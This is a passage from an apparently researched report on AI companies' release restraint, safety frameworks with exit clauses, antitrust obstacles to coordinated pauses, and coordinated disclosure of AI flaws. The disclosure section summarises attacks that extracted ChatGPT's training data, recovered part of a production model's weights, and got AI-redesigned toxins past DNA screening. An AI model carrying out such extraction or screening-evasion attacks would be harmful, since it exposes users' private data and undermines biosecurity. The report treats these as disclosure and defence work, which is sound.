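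An earlier account describes other motives for OpenAI. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article from February 2023 in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that nobody at the company had been "that enamored" of the chatbot. OpenAI had shelved it in favour of specialised tools and revived it in November 2022 when those tools failed to catch on with its own staff. The article also mentions excitement over Stable Diffusion. These explanations are compatible with the rumour, and Brockman had little reason in 2023 to volunteer that a rival had frightened his company.

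### From ChatGPT to Bard

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard, and begins testing it with outsiders |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft adds OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude, and OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
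| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

Google at first defended its caution. About a week after ChatGPT appeared, employees at a company meeting asked whether Google was losing its lead. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products, a risk a start-up did not have to worry about, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. As late as 27 January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted a spokesperson as saying Google needed to consider "the broader societal impacts" of such technology.

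Google had already given its staff 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz, citing a Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, who ran the project, remembered the request as "quality over speed, but fast". The resulting chatbot, Bard, ran on LaMDA, which executives had repeatedly judged unfit for the public. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 news report, says Google lowered its standards for the launch, causing unease among staff.

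Google officially said it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it wasn't perfect, because people were now so excited about chatbots. Chatbots still had their known faults, and both Google's and Microsoft's February demonstrations contained factual errors. No new evidence had shown chatbots to be safer than Google thought. ChatGPT's first weeks had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, which reduced the risk to Google's reputation but left the risk to users much the same.

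Pichai said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot even without ChatGPT, "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. Nemade is convinced that Google would have held the technology back without pressure from OpenAI. Neither is an ideal source, because Pichai has an interest in appearing to have had a plan and Nemade had stopped working on the chatbot in 2020. The 100-day deadline at least shows that ChatGPT's release determined how fast Google moved.

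Anthropic's position changed in the same winter. When it launched Claude in March, it explained that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and was not confident that it would go well. Amodei later said of the decision, "the arms race has kicked off. So now we can release". His original reason for holding back had lapsed, as one would expect with parallel restraint. But commercial pressure would also have led to a launch at about the same time, and nothing public from inside Anthropic in 2022 distinguishes between the two explanations.

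In a 2023 CSET paper, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors praised Anthropic's delay as a costly signal that the company took safety seriously. They contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to have provoked. Altman was reportedly displeased. Anthropic was no longer waiting for others to go first by March 2024, when it was selling Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as the most capable system then available by some measures.

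### Voice cloning

A voice cloning system learns to imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Three large companies announced such systems but withheld them, citing the risk of misuse such as impersonation. Meta's Voicebox, announced in June 2023, needed two seconds of speech. OpenAI's Voice Engine, previewed in March 2024, needed fifteen seconds, and OpenAI also pointed out that it was an election year. Microsoft's VALL-E 2, announced in June 2024, needed three seconds, and its researchers reported that its output matched human speech in quality on standard tests.

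While large companies withheld voice cloning, anyone could buy it from ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by two Polish engineers, which opened its cloning service in January 2023. Within days, users of the forum 4chan were making celebrities' voices read out racist abuse, and the company restricted cloning to paying customers. A year later, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters an automated call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Audio analysts traced the voice to ElevenLabs' software. Investors valued the company at over $1 billion that month and at $11 billion in February 2026.

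But companies did not rush to release voice cloning as they had rushed to release chatbots in early 2023. OpenAI had built Voice Engine in late 2022 and was already using it for the ready-made voices in ChatGPT. It therefore earned money from the technology while withholding the part that copies real people. A year after the preview, only a small group of partners could use the cloning feature. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was offering custom voices to approved business customers who supplied a recording of the speaker's consent. Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 as a research project but from 2024 sold a similar service on much the same terms. Meta did not release Voicebox, and in 2025 it bought PlayAI, a start-up that sold cloned voices.

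In August 2025 Microsoft researchers published VibeVoice, an open model that could imitate a speaker from a sample. Within about two weeks they disabled the code, saying that people had used it in ways the researchers had not intended, but copies had already spread. One part of Microsoft had given away roughly what another part would sell only to vetted customers, which suggests that the company had no single judgment about the risk.

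### What waiting costs

A company that withholds a product gives up what the product would have earned, and once a rival launches, it may also lose some of its existing business. Google lost almost no existing business by withholding face search, since no one stopped using Google because Clearview existed. The loss from withholding a chatbot was potentially enormous, because people who can ask ChatGPT a question may not type it into a search engine and see the advertisements there.

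This explanation is best supported at Google, by interviews and reported deadlines. The search business was a reason to withhold LaMDA before November 2022, because an offensive chatbot could damage a trusted brand, and a reason to launch afterwards. Microsoft's position was different from the start. Fortune (2023) pointed out that a seller of workplace software could see obvious uses for OpenAI's tools, while the benefits to Google were less clear. Fortune also reported that Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023.

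Voice cloning also fits, but the motive in this case is inferred. ElevenLabs sells to audiobook publishers, game studios and call centres, and its growth took little business from Meta's advertising or Microsoft's office software. No internal document or interview shows that executives at either company held back voice cloning for this reason.

Anthropic fits this pattern less well. A chatbot would have been its main product, and Amodei knew that a launch could make the company's fortune, yet he waited. A $500 million investment from the cryptocurrency firm FTX may have made waiting easier, but a company that considered only money would have launched in the summer of 2022. Amazon is an exception in the opposite direction. Its police contracts were worth almost nothing to it, yet it defended them until there were mass street protests. The money a company would lose by waiting is therefore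 a better guide to how long its restraint will last than to whether it will begin.

Legal risk is a competing explanation for why companies held back face search. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent, and Facebook had paid heavily under that law, whereas no comparable law restricted chatbots. Meta's later plans help to distinguish the two explanations. In February 2026 the New York Times reported from internal documents that Meta planned to let its camera-equipped glasses identify people the wearer looked at. The Illinois law was still in force, but Meta was now selling millions of pairs of glasses and wanted to stay ahead of competitors, so what was once a controversial extra had become a reason to buy one of its main new products.

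## Joint guidelines and conditional promises, 2022 to 2026

Most developers that held back AI systems before 2023 did so separately. On 2 June 2022, however, three competitors, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint advice on releasing language models. Cohere is a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. AI21 Labs had followed OpenAI's lead over GPT-2 in 2019, though it doubted the danger. Over the next four years, developers signed several broader sets of promises, and some also wrote policies setting out what they would do if a rival took less care.

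### The joint statement of 2022

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommended that developers ban uses such as spam, fraud and fake grassroots campaigns, and enforce the ban with measures such as limits on how fast customers could query a model, content filters, or approval of each customer's product before launch. It also recommended that developers test their models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data, document known weaknesses, publish what they learned about misuse, and treat the workers who review a model's output with respect.

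Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each supplied a supportive quotation, but none promised anything specific. Percy Liang of Stanford University welcomed the statement as a first step and wanted universities and civil society to help write more detailed rules.

The three companies called their principles preliminary and expected them to change significantly. They did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before a developer should withhold it, whether developers should publish weights, or what should happen to a company that ignored the advice. They based the principles on their experience of selling hosted access and hoped that open developers would find them useful too. But a developer that publishes its weights can't limit queries or approve customers' products, so following the advice would have been a far greater burden for EleutherAI than for the companies that wrote it.

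No signatory is known to have given up a release because of the statement. OpenAI and AI21 already kept their weights private for commercial reasons.

### Promises to governments

In October 2023 the Partnership on AI, the association that Salesforce had consulted before publishing CTRL, released its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance varied its advice by how capable a model was and how its developer meant to release it. It advised developers of the most capable models to start with staged or restricted access, and to consider publishing the weights only once they were confident that they could manage the risks. The Partnership could not enforce this, and each developer decided for itself when it was confident enough. Meta, a founding member of the Partnership, published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it launched the model in July 2024, and called the largest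 version the first frontier-level open model.

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments it had obtained directly from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, including Cohere and Stability AI, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, guard unreleased weights against theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study AI's effects on society, and build systems that address problems such as disease. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market.

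None of the eight commitments required a company to withhold a model. Stability AI could sign and keep publishing its model weights, because the promise to guard them applied only until their release.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros don't necessarily show poor security, because a company with excellent security that keeps the details secret would also score zero. OpenAI's high score doesn't show that it held anything back, since the commitments did not require it to.

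The first of these joint texts to include a promise to stop came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed it, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Each promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own level, so one that thought a danger was small could set a high level and go ahead, whatever its rivals believed.

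*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. These criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. But most of the companies had not specified which capabilities would make them pause development, a gap that bears directly on the promise to stop.

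### Clauses that follow a less careful rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers abilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In an April 2025 revision, the company added an exit clause, a term that lets a company relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

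Under the clause, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders could easily check the public acknowledgement, but the other conditions depend largely on OpenAI's own assessment, made when it would be losing business to the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

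The clause may not last in this form. In August 2026 OpenAI found that an unreleased model might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is looser than OpenAI's clause. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and says that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause requires a rival to release a dangerous system first, while Google's wording requires only that others have failed to adopt similar protections. It also doesn't commit Google to staying ahead of them.

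An example shows how an exit clause differs from deference. Suppose labs A and B each have a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and safeguards are rated from 0 (none) to 10. A thinks such a model needs safeguards rated 8, and B thinks 4 is enough.

| What the labs do | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgment | 8 | 4 |
| A uses an exit clause like OpenAI's | 5 | 4 |
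| B defers to A | 8 | 8 |

A stops at 5 because the clause requires it to remain more protective than B. If both labs had started at 8 and B had then released its model at 4, the release would have lowered both labs' safeguards. The less cautious lab sets the level for both under an exit clause, whereas the more cautious lab does under deference. Deference has a drawback too, because if B is right about the danger, its extra safeguards annoy its customers without any benefit.

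Exit clauses can also spread mistakes. If five developers each have a 16% chance of underestimating a danger, the chance that at least one of them does is about 58%, as in the unilateralist's curse. That developer would release a poorly protected model with or without exit clauses, but the clauses may lead the other four to loosen their safeguards too, even though they estimated the danger correctly.

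### For and against following

The usual defence of exit clauses is that once B's model is on sale, a criminal whom A turns away can use B's instead. A's restraint then loses it customers, income and perhaps its best researchers without benefiting the public.

This argument is persuasive when the danger is misuse and one supplier can serve every criminal. It is much weaker for accidents. If each model had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second would raise the total risk from 1% to 1.99%. It also matters whether B can reverse its release. If B runs a hosted service, it may restore its safeguards after a scandal, and A would have lowered its own needlessly.

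A less obvious defence of an exit clause is that it may discourage rivals from cutting corners. Suppose B gains 3 in new customers by releasing early while A waits. If A follows at once, B loses that gain and still bears its share of the added danger, for a payoff of -1. B would do better to wait, for a payoff of 0. But the threat to follow deters B only if B believes in the danger. If B thinks the model is harmless, it expects 0 whether it releases early or waits, so the threat gives it no reason to wait.

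### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause even if other developers did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, though the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

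Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the reasoning. The total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the second list alone. It adds three promises that depend on its competitors:

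| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
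| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has helped double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises don't apply to weaker models.

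The second promise could require something very close to deference. If all its rivals were more careful than Anthropic thought necessary, Anthropic would still have to wait until it matched them. But one careless competitor with a highly capable model would cancel this duty. The promises therefore do not cover the case that Anthropic says worries it, in which several developers are equally advanced and one of them cuts corners. In that case Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", and Anthropic (2026) clarifies that it remains free to do so.

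*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, credits the company with honesty about its constraints but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The old promise was less firm than it sounded, since a company can rewrite a voluntary policy, and Anthropic published nine versions in under three years. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and so gave up the unconditional promise before any rival had forced it to. While the promise stood, it at least put the burden on Anthropic to explain any decision to go ahead.

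OpenAI has a much older promise that points the other way. Its 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter does not define such a project or what counts as close, so OpenAI could always say that no rival qualified. The promise also has a legal problem, because although OpenAI could stop competing on its own, a rival would presumably have to consent to its help, and the two would then have an agreement.

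### Why rivals avoid contracts

To address the problem of the careless competitor, A and B could sign a contract in which both promise safeguards of 8, let an inspector check, and agree to pay a penalty for cheating. Such a contract might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example.

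A company that holds back on its own makes no agreement, even if it does so because a rival is worried, since American courts do not treat knowingly similar conduct as a conspiracy without further evidence. Lab B can therefore lawfully defer to lab A if it decides for itself, but legal problems start when A seeks assurance that B will defer.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) compares several designs for a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. Labs that each decide for themselves under public pressure face little legal risk. A formal agreement to stop could be illegal *per se*. An arrangement in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties,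 would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, in which customers could claim three times their losses and state governments could sue regardless of what federal officials thought.

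Some evidence suggests that these fears affect what companies do. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large American developers. The members wanted to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. Meserole said that they had been cautious even about discussing how to detect this, and had not discussed how to counter it. All six companies would gain from stopping the copying, so rivalry is an unlikely reason for their reluctance to discuss it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models when they evaluated each other's work in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason.

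Competition law is also a convenient excuse for not cooperating. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. A competition lawyer maintains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI welcomed a proposed exemption partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Even if competition law can explain why A and B have no contract, it does not explain why either would lower its own safeguards.

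### Guidance and exemptions by late 2026

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce American competition law, made matters less certain in December 2024 by withdrawing their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, and later extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). By August they had issued no guidance on AI safety. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

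There is a precedent for moving faster. In April 2014 the same agencies announced that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous because the announcement did not bind private plaintiffs, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. In July 2026 members of both parties proposed a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious dangers, including weapons development, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no Senate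 action after the bill's introduction.

The bill has safeguards against cartels. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The Attorney General could still seek to stop an agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the overall danger. Just Security argues that these terms make abuse highly unlikely, though its authors advised the bill's sponsors.

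The terms could cause more trouble for a company that defers to a rival's caution than for one that shares it. Suppose B signs an agreement to delay because A is alarmed, while B's own staff message one another that A is exaggerating. B could say it signed in case A was right, but a plaintiff would cite those messages to argue that B's real purpose was to avoid competing with A.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration accused them of trying to shut out competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing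 of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion echoes the old objection to the principle of conformity, that mutual deference makes a cartel more stable. However, in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official says that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of competition experts. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Another warned that if regulators began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon weigh other social goals too. A third preferred that the government regulate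 AI directly. Felstead also considers a statute the cleanest solution, since companies that stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. Those companies would, however, be obeying the law rather than deferring to a rival.

A lawsuit is testing whether separate public promises are as legally safe as companies have assumed. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on executives' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that some conversations about the pace of development would need a waiver from competition law. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said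 his company would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

If a court accepts that argument, conditional promises will become riskier to publish. A company's announcement that it will match its rivals' caution resembles an offer, and a rival that makes a similar promise may seem to have accepted it. Cautious lawyers would then advise a company that wanted to defer to do so silently, and its rivals could not rely on its restraint, nor could outsiders recognise it.

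## Embargoes and coordinated disclosure of flaws in AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Under coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw in another organisation's software tells the owner privately and publishes only after a set time or a fix. Researchers call the period of silence an embargo. The custom is older than AI companies' promises of restraint and, unlike many of them, doesn't depend on what rivals do. Since 2023, researchers at AI companies have applied it to flaws in AI models, including their competitors' models.

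### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher at lab A finds on 1 March that lab B's chatbot sometimes shows customers one another's messages. Under a typical policy, the following happens:

1. The researcher sends B a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. B acknowledges the report and confirms the flaw. If B doesn't answer, the researcher can ask an outside coordinator to reach it.
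3. A deadline runs from the day of the report. It is commonly 90 days, which in this case ends on 30 May.
4. B fixes the flaw, and the researcher may wait a few more weeks while customers install the fix.
5. The researcher publishes, whether or not B has finished.

In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, adopted a policy that gave owners 90 days to fix a flaw and 30 more for the fix to reach users (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a similar policy. Anthropic also allowed 90 days, but only seven if attackers were already using the flaw. It turned to a coordinator after 30 days without a reply and waited 45 days after a fix before sharing full technical details.

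A and B may disagree about how much harm publication would do. B usually wants the flaw kept secret until every customer has the fix. The researcher may think the flaw trivial, or think B so slow that customers would be safer with a public warning, but still waits 90 days before acting on their own judgment. If they would otherwise have published at once, they are deferring to B for those 90 days.

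The embargo needs no contract between A and B. The researcher loses little by waiting, and the wait ends on a known date, whatever B wants. Waiting is also normal practice, so the researcher can expect other finders to do the same. In 1939, Joliot's team refused to delay its fission results partly because it doubted that everyone else would wait. AI companies also have a selfish reason to keep the custom, since B's researchers may find the next flaw in A's product.

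A finder who waits to disclose a flaw mainly risks losing credit for it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI labs store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Researchers could later use these to prove who was first, much as Szilard's allies meant to use journal submission dates.

### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

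On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely. By 31 July he and his colleagues had worked out that it was reproducing text from its training data, sometimes including real people's contact details. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, as they recount in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), reports recovering more than ten thousand passages for about $200.

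In early August, several other people independently noticed the odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but none realised that the text came from the training data. Nasr's team was therefore keeping quiet about the meaning of behaviour that was already public.

OpenAI had blocked the attack by the time the paper appeared. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* describes a failed attempt to repeat it. The block may not have covered every version of the product. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a test in which the attack apparently still worked through Microsoft's cloud service.

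The researchers warned that blocking one attack does not remove the underlying flaw, which is that the model has memorised parts of its training data. Removing memorised data from a model is harder than fixing an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can often do by rewriting a few lines. The 90-day embargo gave OpenAI enough time to block one route to the data, but the memorised text was still in the model when the embargo ended.

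Nasr and colleagues followed standard practice when they held back a finding that would have embarrassed OpenAI, their employer's main competitor. Both sides recognised the danger, and there is little sign that Nasr's team thought it less serious than OpenAI did. The team wrote that nobody should use such models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards.

### Part of a commercial model, 2024

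A case the following year came closer to deference. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could work out a small part of a commercial model's weights from its answers. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind or at universities, and one member worked at OpenAI. For under $20, they recovered one layer of each of two older OpenAI models. They also found the width of a newer model, which helps outsiders guess its total size.

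| Step | ChatGPT's training data | Part of commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | July 2023 | Idea in 2020, working test in November 2023 |
| Notice to owners | 30 August 2023 | December 2023 |
| Fix | By publication, at least in part | Google after 90 days, OpenAI on 3 March 2024 |
| Publication | 28 November 2023 | March 2024 |

The dates in the right-hand column come mainly from the team's accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Both companies' fixes made the attack more expensive but not impossible.

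Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer they had recovered, though they worried that someone might extend the attack. They still waited for the fixes before publishing. They asked OpenAI's permission before testing its models, deleted the data afterwards, and left the newer model's width out of the paper at OpenAI's request.

The wait looks like deference, since the team held back even though it thought the immediate danger was slight. The missing number is weaker evidence of deference, because OpenAI may have wanted it secret either for safety or to keep it from competitors. The post also describes the omission as part of a disclosure agreement, so by publication the team was keeping its word, whatever it thought of the risk.

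While Carlini and colleagues were at work, another group independently found the same flaw. Carlini's team took this as a reason to publish once the fixes were in place, because malicious people would probably find it too.

### DNA-order screening, 2023 to 2025

Companies that make DNA to order check each order for genes that could produce something dangerous, such as a toxin. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this stage a choke point, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. In 2023 a team led from Microsoft began testing whether the checks would detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned.

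The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants on a computer and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through. The team kept the result confidential and worked with the suppliers to patch the systems. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, names four DNA synthesis companies as partners. In a second trial, the patched systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reported for the engineering site GlobalSpec. Nobody knows how many of the variants would work as real proteins, because the team had only computer predictions.

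Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* on 2 October 2025. They left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and placed them with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that vets each request for access. This restriction had no end date, although the embargo on the weakness itself had ended.

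This embargo lasted about two years, with no 90-day limit. It could last that long because everyone involved agreed about the danger, so nobody had to defer to someone else's caution. The finders also didn't compete with the screening suppliers, and the suppliers all wanted their patches in place before the gap became public. Bostrom and colleagues' simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to share the evidence until everyone agrees, and it worked here among a few organisations that already knew one another's role.

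### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

A company can also place an embargo on its own discoveries. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules made "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company now giving away its work on transformers, the design behind most modern language models.

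People had argued for such delays on safety grounds before 2025. Wasil and colleagues note that in 2023 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that AI's culture of open publication might have to end. They add that Anthropic said it rarely published work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

The details of the reported rules point more towards competition. A 90-day embargo on a flaw gives the developer time to repair it, but a paper about a better training method contains nothing to repair, so a fixed six-month delay mainly gives the company a head start. Former researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding such work can't be a safety measure, because overestimating a model doesn't make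 the public safer.

The same researchers said that DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Its motive could have been caution, courtesy or fear of retaliation. If OpenAI learned of the weaknesses privately, withholding the work would have served the same purpose as coordinated disclosure. Otherwise, it left OpenAI's customers exposed to flaws that nobody was fixing.

### Flaws with many owners, and owners who do not answer

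Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw affects only one developer. A flaw in an AI model often affects several, because developers build their models in similar ways and an attack on one may work on others. Two research teams each had to work out whom to notify. Carlini and colleagues notified every vulnerable service they knew of, and several more that a variant of the attack might affect. Nasr's team wrote to the makers of the public models it had tested.

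*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that outside researchers lack a common channel for reporting flaws in AI systems. It proposes a standard report form and a shared centre that would pass each report to all affected developers. It also asks companies to accept reports about many kinds of flaw and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A shared centre would help with hosted models but could do little about copies people have already downloaded.

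Sometimes the people responsible for fixing a flaw are known but slow. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites, found a critical flaw in it in 2024 and stalled for months because they could not agree on a fix. They had found the flaw themselves, so no outsider had set a deadline for disclosing it.

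Finders can be lenient too. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. It gave the owners of the affected systems another 30 days. The extra time may protect users while an overworked volunteer finishes a repair, but owners have less reason to hurry if missed deadlines have no consequences.

### Finding the same flaw twice

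An embargo protects the public only while nobody else finds the flaw. If there is a 5% chance that someone else will find it in any 30-day period, the chance that it stays secret for 90 days is 0.95³, or about 86%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance of discovery to 30%, the chance of secrecy falls to 0.7³, or about 34%. An owner who assumes on day 90 that the flaw is still secret will then usually be wrong, and customers who haven't been told about it can't protect themselves.

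These percentages are only illustrative, but Anthropic reports that more flaws are being rediscovered as models improve. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and other people can use similar tools.

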